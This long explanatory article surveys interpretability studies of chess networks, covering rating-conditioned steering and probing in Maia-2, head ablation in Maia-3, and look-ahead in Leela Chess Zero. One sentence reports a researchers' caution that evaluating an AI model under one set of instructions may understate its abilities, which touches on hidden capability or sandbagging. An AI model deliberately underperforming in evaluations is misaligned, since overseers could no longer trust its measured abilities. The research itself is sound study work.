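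Even a perfect recovery would not locate the mechanism that makes Maia-2 predict blunders, as Jiao and colleagues state. In the original network, the rating acts in the attention blocks and the output layer stays the same. Retraining that layer therefore compensates for a change made earlier in the network, without revealing what caused it.

### Steering towards a concept

Jiao and colleagues also tried the reverse, changing the network's activations while keeping the original output layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of features, with only a few active at once. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original vector and penalizes each active feature. The autoencoder they used for steering has 16,384 features for a vector of 1,024 numbers.

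To find the features for a concept, the researchers ran positions with and without it through Maia-2 at a middle rating. They then ranked the features by how well each one's activity separated the two groups. For the threat on g5, a high-ranking feature would usually be more active when the piece there is under threat.

Steering takes place in the second attention block, at the feed-forward step, which transforms each token after attention has combined information from all of them. Jiao and colleagues averaged the output of this step over the eight tokens and converted it to features. They then multiplied the selected features by a number α, converted the result back, and let the network finish its prediction:

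h′ = αh for the selected features, and h′ = h for the rest

Here h is a feature's activity before steering and h′ is its activity afterwards. The researchers tried 1 to 20 features and values of α from 2 to 20, and used training positions to choose the best combination for each concept and rating.

On the test positions, steering raised best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%. At ratings below the original switch, it reduced blunders from 52.5% to 32.1%, and the share of predictions that failed to deal with the concept from 93.7% to 48.6%. Steering randomly selected features reduced blunders to 47.3% and these failures to 83.8%, so a small part of the improvement does not depend on choosing the right concept.

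This result is stronger evidence than it would be if steering added a fixed vector, because steering multiplies each selected feature's activity by α. A feature with zero activity stays at zero for any α, so steering cannot insert a threat that the low-rating state lacks. Wherever amplifying the selected features produced the best move, at least one of them must already have been active. The experiment does not rule out that the signal was present but too weak, since multiplying by 10 or 20 would also strengthen a weak signal.

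Random features are a fairly lenient control because only a few of the 16,384 features are active in any position. Most randomly chosen features will be inactive, and multiplying them has no effect. A stricter control would amplify features that are active in the position but unrelated to the concept.

Steering might also have worked by adding to what the network represents instead of changing how the network uses that information. To check, Jiao and colleagues applied their original probes to the steered activations. Probe accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points on average, within the one-point margin they had set for calling it practically unchanged. Amplifying features that indicate the concept would be expected to raise accuracy slightly. The rise is about as large as the variation in probe accuracy between ratings, so it is reasonable to treat both as minor.

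Steering recovers much less than retraining, partly because it amplifies at most 20 features, while retraining adjusts nearly two million weights using the correct answers. Sparse autoencoders also lose some information. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* (2024) reports that they recovered much of Chess-GPT's board state, with an F1 score of 0.85, but did not match linear probes. The unchanged output layer may also rank another move first despite the stronger signal, as Leela's final output sometimes does when a middle layer had ranked the solution first.

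Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing an AI model under one set of instructions may understate its abilities. They add that their experiments do not establish that language models work the same way, or that a weak answer is a sign of deliberate concealment.

### The part of Maia-2 that the rating cannot reach

The main objection to the probe results is that Maia-2's convolutional tower processes the position before the rating enters the network. Tang and colleagues probed the tower's output in their original study and pointed out that this design forced the accuracy to be flat across ratings. The attention blocks after the tower add their outputs to the residual stream, which still carries the tower's output. A probe after these blocks can therefore succeed at every rating by reading information that the rating did not affect.

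Most of the 172 concepts are simple enough for the tower's 12 convolutional blocks to compute. For example, whether a piece has more attackers than defenders depends only on nearby pieces and those along a few lines. The flat accuracy across ratings may therefore not be evidence that a network able to drop this information at low ratings would learn to keep it.

The objection has limits. Jiao and colleagues averaged the eight tokens before probing, and each token comes from one of the tower's eight maps through the same linear step. Averaging the tokens therefore averages the maps, so the tower directly contributes only one number per square. This is probably too little to encode all 172 concepts accurately, so some of what the probes detect must have passed through later steps that the rating can influence. Those steps could also have cancelled information from the tower at low ratings,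 but they evidently did not for these concepts.

To test how much the objection matters, researchers could average the tokens before the first attention block and train the same probes on the result as a baseline. If these probes were also right 96% of the time, the flat curves would be almost entirely a consequence of the design. If they were right only 75% of the time, the attention blocks would be adding about 20 points of accuracy at every rating, including the lowest, and the case against the less-computation account would be much stronger. Jiao and colleagues don't report this baseline, or one for the raw board or an untrained network.

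The objection applies less to the retraining and steering experiments, because they test whether the best move can be recovered from the low-rating state, regardless of where the information in that state came from. But the tower's analysis is available at every rating, so the best move may be easier to recover than in a network that receives the rating at the start.

### Evaluations and longer lines of play

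Earlier probes on Maia-2 found something that did change with the rating. Tang and colleagues used 500,000 Lichess positions to compare the tower's output with the final state after the attention blocks, probing each for two kinds of information. The first was simple facts, such as whether the player to move has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. Probe accuracy on these facts after the attention blocks was about the same at every rating.

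The other kind was Stockfish's judgements, including its overall evaluation of the position and its bonuses and penalties for how well the pieces are placed. These became easier to read from the final state as the stated rating rose, in both middlegames and endgames. They were harder to read after the attention blocks than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest the blocks may be adjusting for human players' imperfections.

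This evidence suggests that the tower computes a fairly good evaluation at every rating, and that the attention blocks preserve less of it when the rating is low. The less-computation account predicts this kind of information loss, although here the model does the analysis first and then loses part of it. The evidence also fits the mixed view, since simple facts are represented about equally well at all ratings and broader judgements less well at low ones.

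Maia-2's final state is used to predict who will win the game as well as the next move. A small advantage is less predictive of the result when both players are likely to blunder later, so a precise evaluation is less useful at low ratings. The loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network analyses the position less thoroughly for weak players. Researchers could test whether the lost information matters for the move by restoring it at a low rating and checking whether the move prediction improves.

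The later study has no probe for these judgements, because all 172 of its concepts are yes-or-no facts. Tang and colleagues say the newer probes in the Maia-2 code repository extend the earlier analysis but do not exactly reproduce all of its results. The two findings are therefore compatible, but an average over the 172 concepts cannot show whether evaluations still become weaker at low ratings under the newer method.

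Evidence from other networks also suggests that the choice of concept matters. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that simple concepts are easiest to read in early layers, while complex ones emerge later. If Maia-2 follows the same pattern, it computes most of the simple concepts before it receives the rating, so the rating can affect the complex ones more. A set of 172 simple concepts would then be the least likely to reveal a difference between ratings.

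None of the 172 concepts concerns what will happen later in a line of play, such as the checkmate in the opening example. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts do not measure planning or search, and propose studying multi-move plans and long-term judgements next. Such concepts would need carefully tested labels.

The results are good evidence that Maia-2 can predict a beginner's blunder without losing simple facts about the board. They are much weaker evidence on whether it looks fewer moves ahead when the rating is low. Running the same probes on Maia-3 would avoid the objection about the tower, because Monroe and colleagues attached the rating to every square at the input. Litman has studied how the rating affects Maia-3 by removing its attention heads one at a time, which measures where in the network the computation happens at each rating.

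## Where Maia-3 does its work as the rating rises

Because the rating can affect every layer of Maia-3, Litman could measure which layers matter to a move at each rating. The version in the study has 23 million weights and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads in each. Litman removed the 128 heads one at a time, at every hundred rating points from 700 to 2500, and found that the most influential heads lie deeper in the network at higher ratings. This seems to fit the less-computation account, because the later layers contribute less when the network predicts a weak player. It is much less clear that their larger contribution at high ratings comes from looking further ahead.

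### Removing the heads one at a time

Most of the test moves are forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Litman used only forks of the king and queen, which are the most damaging because the opponent has to answer the check and the forking piece then takes the queen. A program searched Lichess games for these forks, keeping only those that capture nothing and leave the forking piece adequately protected on its new square. Litman collected 500 positions each for forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks. The study leaves out queen forks, which usually lead only to a trade of queens, and king forks, which are rarely possible.

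For each position and rating, Litman ablated each head in turn and recorded the change in the fork's logit. With 128 heads and 19 ratings, this makes 2,432 ablations per position. To summarise them, Litman computed a causal centre of mass at each rating:

centre of mass = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

The sums include all the heads, and a head's effect is the absolute change in the move's logit when that head is removed.

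The centre of mass can move deeper because the network adds late work while its early work stays the same. Suppose only three heads matter to a move, in layers 2, 5 and 7. If their effects at a low rating are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the centre is (1.2 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 0.8, or 3.0. If their effects at a high rating are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the centre is (1.2 + 2.5 + 3.5) / 1.6, or 4.5, although no calculation has moved from one layer to another.

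### The shift for forks

Litman's main figures come only from positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at all 19 ratings, between 238 and 368 positions for each piece. From 700 to 2500, the centre of mass moved deeper by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for the other pieces. For every piece, it moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps. To test whether chance could explain this, Litman shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced shifts this large. The shifts are still modest, with the centre for rook forks moving from about layer 3.1 to layer 3.6.

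Because of this selection, the network chooses the same move throughout. It relies relatively little on the late heads to pick the fork at 700, and a good deal more at 2500. Since the move stays the same, the shift cannot be a side effect of switching to a different one. But we can learn little from the study's main figures about blunders like those Jiao and colleagues examined in Maia-2, where the first choice changes.

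Most of the shift happens at the bottom of the scale, between very weak players and those a few hundred points above them. For knight forks, the step from 700 to 800 moved the centre by 0.169 layers, while the seven steps from 1800 to 2500 moved it by 0.139 in total. Every step changes the rating input by the same amount, so the uneven response comes from the network. This would be strange if the centre tracked how far ahead a player calculates. Players rated 2500 presumably calculate a good deal better than those rated 1800, and the formula for expected scores treats a 700-point gap the same anywhere on the scale.

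### The heads that grow

Litman also followed individual heads and found the pattern from the made-up example, in which the early head stays as it was and later ones join it. Head 8 in layer 2 had a nearly constant effect of 0.5 to 0.75 logits on forks by every piece across ratings. Two later heads, head 2 in layer 5 and head 12 in layer 7, had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, these two heads accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads.

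Each token in Maia-3 is a square, so a researcher can draw a head's attention on the board. That attention has two parts: the usual match between queries and keys, and a term that Monroe and colleagues call geometric attention bias. The bias mostly reflects how squares are related, such as being a knight's move apart, but it also changes with the board position. In one head of a related Leela network, for example, it covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end.

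Litman plotted the three heads' attention on a position from a Maia-3 self-play game at a stated rating of 2400. The layer-2 head attended to valuable pieces that stood diagonally near each other. The layer-5 head followed the knight's L-shaped move, and attended most strongly from a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork it and another piece. The layer-7 head showed a similar but more diffuse pattern. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head supplies rough information, such as where the forkable pieces are, and that the later heads add more exact geometry as the rating rises.

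A single attention map is weak evidence for this, as Litman's own earlier work illustrates. In a July 2026 blog post about the 5-million-weight version of Maia-3, Litman examined an attention head in layer 5 at a stated rating of 2700. Removing it lowered the logit of knight forks by 2.94 on average and displaced the fork from first place in 62 of 100 positions, while removing any other head in that layer did so in at most 11. This ablation showed that the head mattered and made it look like a fork detector. However, early checks suggested that forks by pawns did not depend on it, and after further tests Litman described its distinctive role as suppressing aimless knight moves.

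Litman also suggests that the layer-2 head may compute something simple that later heads reuse. Its constant effect across ratings counts somewhat against this. Removing a head also disrupts any later heads that build on its output, so if the heads whose effects grow with rating depended on the layer-2 head, removing it should do more damage at 2500 than at 700. The late heads may instead contribute to the fork's score separately, without extending a chain of calculation. Removing the layer-2 and layer-5 heads together would help test this. If they work separately, the joint effect should be close to the sum of their individual effects.

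Only one feed-forward step and the output stage follow the layer-7 head, so later steps have little room to give its output less weight. Its small effect at 700 therefore probably means that its own output is weaker or different, which favours the view that the late heads compute less at low ratings. But a change in the choice of move would also be likely to appear at the end of the network, so this head could be part of the step from representation to move. Litman shows no attention maps at low ratings, so it would be useful to check whether the layer-5 head still connects the queen to the forking square at 700.

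### Quiet moves and blunders

The centre of mass also moves deeper for moves that have nothing to do with forks. Litman measured it in the fork positions for Maia-3's most likely alternative to the fork and for its most likely blunder, meaning a move that leaves a piece free to take. Litman selected each move at a stated rating of 1500 and followed that same move across all 19 ratings. The table gives the shift, in layers, from a rating of 700 to 2500.

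| Forking piece | Fork | Best alternative | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Knight | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Quiet moves, which capture nothing, give no check and create no new threat, also shifted deeper. Between a third and a half of the shift for forks is therefore a general change that affects quiet moves too, and only the rest is specific to forks.

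These comparisons also control for confidence, and they show that depth does not simply follow probability. A fork that wins the queen is a strong move, and Maia-3 might just use its later layers more for moves it gives a higher probability. If so, a move that loses probability as the rating rises should shift towards the early layers or stay where it is. The best alternatives and the blunders both lost probability, but both shifted deeper. The probability of the best alternatives fell from 0.13–0.15 at a rating of 700 to 0.06–0.09 at 2500. The blunders lost more than half of their probability in the pawn, knight and rook positions, and a third in the bishop positions.

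This control does not rule out a related explanation, that the late heads may raise the logits of forks and lower those of blunders more strongly at high ratings. The centre of mass does not depend on the direction of an effect, so both changes would make it deeper. This would fit the different-choice account fairly well, because the late heads would be strengthening a preference between moves rather than computing new facts about them. Separate figures for heads that raise a move's logit and heads that lower it would help, but Litman leaves the role of the suppressing heads to later work.

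Litman edited the boards to find out which part of a fork causes the additional shift. Moving the enemy king to a nearby safe square, for example, turns the fork into an attack on the queen alone. For knights, the shift was 0.86 layers for the full fork, 0.40 for a check without an attack on the queen, and 0.34 for an attack on the queen without check. A knight move that attacked two pieces, neither of them a king or queen, gave a shift of 0.56. Attacking two pieces at once therefore seems to matter, at least for knights. For pawns, Litman could not distinguish the shift for the full fork from the shift for the check alone.

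Litman notes that 0.86 is more than the sum of 0.40 and 0.34, which is consistent with the network treating a fork as more than the sum of its parts. But a centre of mass is an average, and shifts in an average need not add up even if the network simply adds a score for the check to a score for the attack on the queen. The earlier post measured the logits directly in the smaller model, where the fork's logit was close to the sum of its parts through most of the network and exceeded it, by about 1.5 logits, only at the end.

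As a further check, Litman applied the logit lens at 18 points between the input and output and recorded where the fork's logit first passed 75% of its final value. For all four pieces, this point came later as the rating rose, with few exceptions.

The two methods agree, but they are less independent than they seem. In an invented example, the early layers bring a fork's logit to 3 at every rating, and the later layers add 0.5 at 700 and 2 at 2500. The final logits are then 3.5 and 5, so the thresholds are about 2.6 and 3.75. The early layers pass the threshold at 700 but not at 2500, even though they contribute the same amount at both ratings. The logit lens therefore confirms that later layers add more to the fork's score at high ratings, but it doesn't show that the network recognises the fork later.

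### Whether the shift follows the length of the line

If the late layers were working out longer lines of play, the shift should be largest for moves that begin long lines. Litman tested this with puzzles that Lichess sorts by theme, using 350 per theme and a coarser set of ratings. Litman measured the excess shift, which is the shift of the puzzle's solution minus that of the best other move in the same position. This subtraction removes the general deepening that affects all moves.

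| Type of move | Excess shift (layers) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Smothered mate (a checkmate by a knight) | 0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Discovered attack | 0.279 | 0.220 to 0.344 |
| Capture of an undefended piece | 0.235 | 0.182 to 0.286 |
| Mate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
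| Very long solution without mate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

The knight forks come from Litman's own set of 500 positions, and the other rows from Lichess puzzles.

The excess shift does not grow with the length of the line. The intervals for mates in one, two and three overlap, and mate in one has the highest value. Taking an undefended piece requires almost no calculation, yet its excess shift is about twice that of a mate in three. The excess shift for sacrifices is indistinguishable from zero, which is perhaps the most telling result, because a player who looks only at the next capture will usually reject a move that gives up material for a later gain.

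Litman concludes that the make-up of a move predicts the shift better than the puzzle's difficulty does. Smothered mates, discovered attacks and forks in general, like knight forks, depend on the relative positions of several pieces. This suggests that the late heads add pattern recognition. Undefended pieces fit this idea less well, because their excess is larger than that of pins and skewers, which also depend on several pieces standing in line.

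The puzzle results do not rule out that Maia-3 plans further ahead at high ratings. The length of a mate measures how far a player must calculate to be sure of it, but the network only has to predict the first move. Many mates in three begin with an obvious check that a network could favour without following the line to its end. Litman also does not report how often Maia-3 chose the correct moves. If it rarely finds mates in three at any rating, those puzzles would show little excess shift even if planning took place in the late layers.

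Research on Leela gives another reason not to equate late layers with calculation. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well Leela's network would play if it chose its move after each layer. Its playing strength was about 1080 after the eleventh of its 15 layers, compared with about 2270 for the final output. The last few layers therefore add most of the network's strength, and a network that used them less might well play like a weaker player. But in these layers Leela also drops some of the solutions it has already found. Of those dropped solutions, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% for the puzzles it solved. Maia-3's late layers may likewise adjust a preference between moves to suit the habits of players at a given rating.

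Language models also seem to use much the same depth for easy and hard problems. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested Qwen-2.5 models on everyday language understanding, school mathematics and contest mathematics. One of their measures finds the layer after which a model mostly strengthens what is already in the residual stream instead of erasing parts of it. In the base model with 32 billion weights, this was layer 43 of 64 for everyday language and layer 46 for both kinds of mathematics. Extra training in long, step-by-step reasoning did not increase the depth either. These results do not conflict with the shift in Maia-3, because Litman changed an input to a fixed network, while these experiments changed the problem or the training. They are consistent with the puzzle finding that a harder problem need not use deeper layers.

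### How human planning changes with practice

Litman compares the direction of the shift with the human results in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Psychologists have long debated whether experts win by recognising patterns or by searching further ahead. Chess is so complex that it is hard to estimate how far ahead a player looked, so van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game, a larger form of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. This game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible positions, which leaves plenty of room for planning.

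The researchers could not observe planning directly, so they fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, extends the most promising line first, and discards poor ones. It also ignores some patterns at random to simulate lapses of attention. Planning depth is the length of the principal variation, the best line for both sides, in the model's search tree. To check the model, the researchers used it to predict how long people took over a move and where they looked on the board, with correlations of about 0.35 and 0.54, respectively.

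In the main experiment, 30 people played computer opponents over five sessions. They planned about 0.26 moves deeper with each session and had fewer lapses. They gained 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these and better attention for 46. Their pattern-based judgements got slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. Among 1,000 mobile app users who had each played at least 100 games, planning also deepened and lapses became less frequent with experience, but judgement improved.

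Deeper planning does not always produce stronger play. In a separate experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further ahead but didn't play measurably better. In the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead.

These depths depend on the model, which estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead. This is more than participants reported, partly because the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A rule that stopped the search sooner lowered the estimates, but they still increased with expertise.

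The parallel with Maia-3 is loose because planning depth is measured in moves and the centre of mass in layers. A layer need not correspond to a move, and a network can use several layers to compute facts about the current board. Litman's claim that deeper planning accounts for much of the human gain in skill is fair, but better attention accounted for more. If the late heads detect forks, their closest parallel in human improvement is the fall in oversights.

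Van Opheusden and colleagues also found that experts were better at reconstructing the patterns on which the model's judgements depend. They suggest that better recognition lets people evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in the debate over pattern recognition and search. If they are right, recognition supports search rather than competing with it. The link is weaker for a network, because its number of layers is fixed and faster recognition does not give it more time.

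### The opposite expectation

There is also a good argument that the shift should have gone the other way. Tom Griffiths, a Princeton professor, suggested to Litman that a more skilled network should compute features such as forks earlier. Computing a feature earlier leaves more layers to use it. A strong player gets more from noticing a fork, for instance by planning a sequence that ends in one, so early detection should help more at a high rating.

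Litman's results went against this expectation, but the argument may apply better to separate networks than to one network at several ratings. Two networks with different training can develop different early layers, but Maia-3 uses the same weights for all ratings. If its early layers already detect forks for strong players, there is little reason to switch this off for weak ones. The constant effect of the layer-2 head is consistent with this. The rating would then change only how much later layers add.

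Griffiths's argument also concerns when a feature becomes available, whereas the centre of mass measures which heads affect the final score. A fork could be available by layer 3 at every rating and still have its largest effect through a head in layer 7. Probing for forks after each layer, at each stated rating, would test the expectation directly. The centre could also move deeper without any change in where the network computes each concept. This would happen if complex concepts emerge later than simple ones in Maia-3, as they do in the networks of *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines*, and strong players' moves depend more on complex concepts.

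### The limits of removing heads

The full study covers only one size of Maia-3, although Litman reports that initial results for the 5-million- and 79-million-weight versions are consistent with its findings. Hand-written filters select the positions, and Litman revised them during the study, for example after noticing that they might be missing discovered checks. An error in a filter would affect every result that uses its positions. Such errors are unlikely to have produced the whole effect, because the rise is monotonic across four pieces, but the smaller differences between types of move are less certain.

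The measure also leaves out half of each layer, because Litman did not remove any of the feed-forward steps that follow the attention heads. In Leela, 63.4% of the solutions the network eventually dropped were still its first choice after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step displaced them. If something similar separates weak from strong play in Maia-3, head ablation would largely miss it.

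Activation patching would show whether the late heads are responsible for missed forks. In 132 of the 500 knight positions, the fork was not Maia-3's first choice at one or more ratings. Researchers could take the positions where the network misses the fork at 700 and replace the layer-5 head's output with its output from a run at 2500 on the same board. If the fork became the first choice, a difference in that head's output would be one cause of the miss. They could also scale up the head's own output at 700. If this restored the fork too, the information was present but had too little influence. If only the copied output worked, the head had probably not computed the fork's geometry at the low rating, as the less-computation account predicts.

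## Look-ahead and whether it has been tested across ratings

Litman's experiments identify the heads that matter to a move, but they do not show whether Maia-3 represents any later moves. The clearest evidence that a chess network can represent later moves comes from Leela Chess Zero. Jenner and colleagues found that, on certain puzzles, Leela's network represents the move it would make after the opponent's reply, and that its choice of first move depends on this representation.

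Leela learned from self-play games, in which a search program guided by an earlier network chose the moves. It takes no rating as an input and never has to predict a weak player's moves. The Leela experiments show that a transformer can look ahead in a single pass, and they provide methods for detecting look-ahead, but they cannot show what happens to it when a network imitates a beginner.

### Choosing the puzzles

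The Leela engine normally combines its network with a search program. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which is still strong. A Lichess account that played directly from a slightly smaller Leela network's policy reached ratings above 2600.

Many positions need no look-ahead, so the researchers searched for ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation. They counted each side's turn as a move, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply.

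A puzzle had to pass three tests. A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights instead of 109 million, had to give no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line, which removed puzzles that simple pattern matching could solve. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%, because if it failed a puzzle, it might be following any of many wrong lines, and the researchers wouldn't know which to look for. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because nobody could predict the third move if the reply were in doubt.

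About 22,500 puzzles passed the filter. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results therefore come mostly from one kind of tactic, and the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%.

### A knight sacrifice

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The first move loses a knight, and only the rook move justifies it.

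The researchers ran the network on this board and on an altered one with a piece on h6. That piece stands between h4 and the king, so the rook no longer gives mate and the sacrifice fails. A program found such alterations by trying hundreds of small changes to each puzzle. It kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the best move below 10% but hardly affected the small network. An obvious change, such as a new pawn that could capture the knight, would usually have affected both networks.

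The researchers then used activation patching. They reran the network on the original board many times, each time replacing the vector for one square at one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered run. In the early layers, h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ on that square. In the late layers, g6 had the largest effect because it is the knight's destination, and Leela computes a move's logit from its starting and destination squares. In the middle layers, h4 had the largest effect. Nothing happens on h4 until the third move, so a network that considered only the immediate move would be unlikely to keep decisive information there.

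Jenner and colleagues measured these effects in log odds, defined for a move with probability p as

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55.

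### From the third move back to the first

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches one of the squares that determine that move's logit. Attention head 12 in layer 12 seems to move much of this information. The head has a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, and in 29.8% of puzzles the largest weight was the one that moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

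When Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the best move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. They describe the head as moving information backward in time, in this example from the rook's arrival on h4 to the knight's arrival on g6.

Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers inspected attention patterns and found that 78 of the 360 heads follow the movement of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles whose lines continue past the third move, they blocked the heads matching the piece that makes that move from carrying information out of its destination square. For example, if a rook would land on h4, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4. They left the link to the rook's starting square intact so the network could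 still represent the move itself. The log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It gives every square y a score based on two vectors, one for y and one for the first move's destination, t₁:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

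Here h_y and h_t₁ are the two squares' vectors, and U and V are tables of learned weights. In the example, the probe receives g6 as the first move's destination and is correct if h4 gets the highest score. After layer 12 it was correct in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line, so it is not an estimate of how often Leela foresees its next move in ordinary play.

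### Calculation or a longer pattern

One reader of a blog post about Jenner and colleagues' work objected that the network might recognise patterns that span several moves. A knight move to g6 is often strong when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the edge of the board. A network could learn this arrangement as a unit that includes h4, without working through the moves in order.

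The experiments don't rule this out. But a learned pattern still counts as look-ahead in the sense used here if it includes the rook's later arrival on h4 and affects the choice of the knight move. The objection is about how general the ability is. The distinction between learned patterns and a more general ability matters less for weak play, because a network that stopped recognising such patterns at low ratings would also be computing less about later moves.

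Small changes to a position can help test for generality, since a model following a rigid pattern should still choose the same line after a change that ruins it. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image-generating model to mark the best move on a picture of the board. When they changed one piece so that a different move became best, the model marked the new move 39.5% of the time and the old one 35.3% of the time. Copying the move from the most similar training position gave the new move in only 6.7% of cases. The model seems to combine sensitivity to the position with some pattern matching, and Leela may do the same.

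### Longer lines, alternatives and replies

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same Leela network to lines of five and seven moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because the results depended heavily on this. A future move's destination mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece the player had moved, as in the knight sacrifice. It mattered least when the future move captured the piece that had just moved.

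This order was the same for the third and fifth moves, and held less clearly for the seventh. Head 12 in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves in some groups of puzzles. These regularities count somewhat against the idea of rigid patterns, because a network that had stored a separate rule for each depth would be unlikely to show them. Cruz doesn't claim to have distinguished real planning from sophisticated pattern matching, however. The seventh move is probably close to the network's limit, since patching its destination had only a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than the same probe on an untrained network.

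Jenner and colleagues had followed a single line in each puzzle, and they called this look-ahead rather than search, which compares several lines. To study alternatives, Cruz needed positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how both lines would continue. Only about 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's destination in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compared the two continuations. The effects were small, and each group of puzzles contained only 36 to 111 positions.

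In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result for a newer Leela network. They broke its layers down into simpler features and traced which features supported each candidate move. The pathways for different candidates ran largely in parallel, so the network evaluates several first moves at once. This does not establish that it looks several moves ahead from each one.

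The evidence is weakest for the opponent's moves. In five-move lines where every move lands on a different square, Cruz's probes identified the destinations of the opponent's replies with high accuracy. But patching those squares had no clear effect on the first move in any group of puzzles where the opponent's squares differed from the player's. The network may hold this information without using it, or may spread it over so many squares that patching one removes little. Jenner and colleagues also suggest that the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, and that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the player's first move look worse.

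This gap matters for studying weak play. The Leela experiments provide good causal evidence for the player's own later moves, but beginners often blunder by overlooking the opponent's next move. In the opening trap, for example, Black's knight move to f6 fails because of White's reply on f7, which is the second move in the sequence.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann and colleagues applied these methods to puzzles that Leela failed even though one of its middle layers had ranked the right move first. They used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that the final output had to be wrong. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure that it could finish the line. This left 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the filters and that Leela solved.

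Look-ahead seems largely intact in these positions, though it could be slightly weaker. Patching the third move's destination in the middle layers again had outsized effects. In 61.6% of the puzzles, setting one attention weight in head 12 of layer 12 to zero had more effect than zeroing the other 4,095. In one mate in two, it cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes found the third move's destination in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Probes on untrained networks also did worse on the failed puzzles, so part of that gap comes from the positions themselves.

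Leela's network also has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues gave it the positions after the right move and after the move Leela preferred. It rated the right move higher in 97.0% of the puzzles. The network's two outputs therefore usually conflicted, but the comparison required two further runs on boards where the first move had already been played. It shows that the network can evaluate the right move after it has been played, which is easier than evaluating it in advance.

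The moves that disappear are mostly aggressive. More than three quarters of the right moves gave check, and a similar share captured something, while in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela's final choice was a quiet move. To track this preference, the researchers calculated how much each layer's favoured moves would change measures such as the safety of the player's king:

preference for a concept = Σ (probability of a move × change in the concept that the move causes)

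The sum covers all legal moves. The concepts came from an old version of Stockfish, which scored king safety and threats with hand-written formulas. Early and middle layers favoured moves that endangered the opponent's king or created threats. Later layers gave increasing weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The steering that recovered 71.7% of these puzzles worked against this preference by shifting the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles that included easy ones, the same shift led the model to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. Random shifts of the same size had far less effect.

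However, in the larger set the shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had ever ranked the right move first. A network that plays more aggressively will do better on puzzles in general, because so many of the solutions are sacrifices. Some of the 71.7% may therefore reflect a general bias toward attacking moves, so the case that Leela had already computed these solutions depends more on the patching and the probes. The network may also have computed some of the other solutions in a form that the logit lens could not detect.

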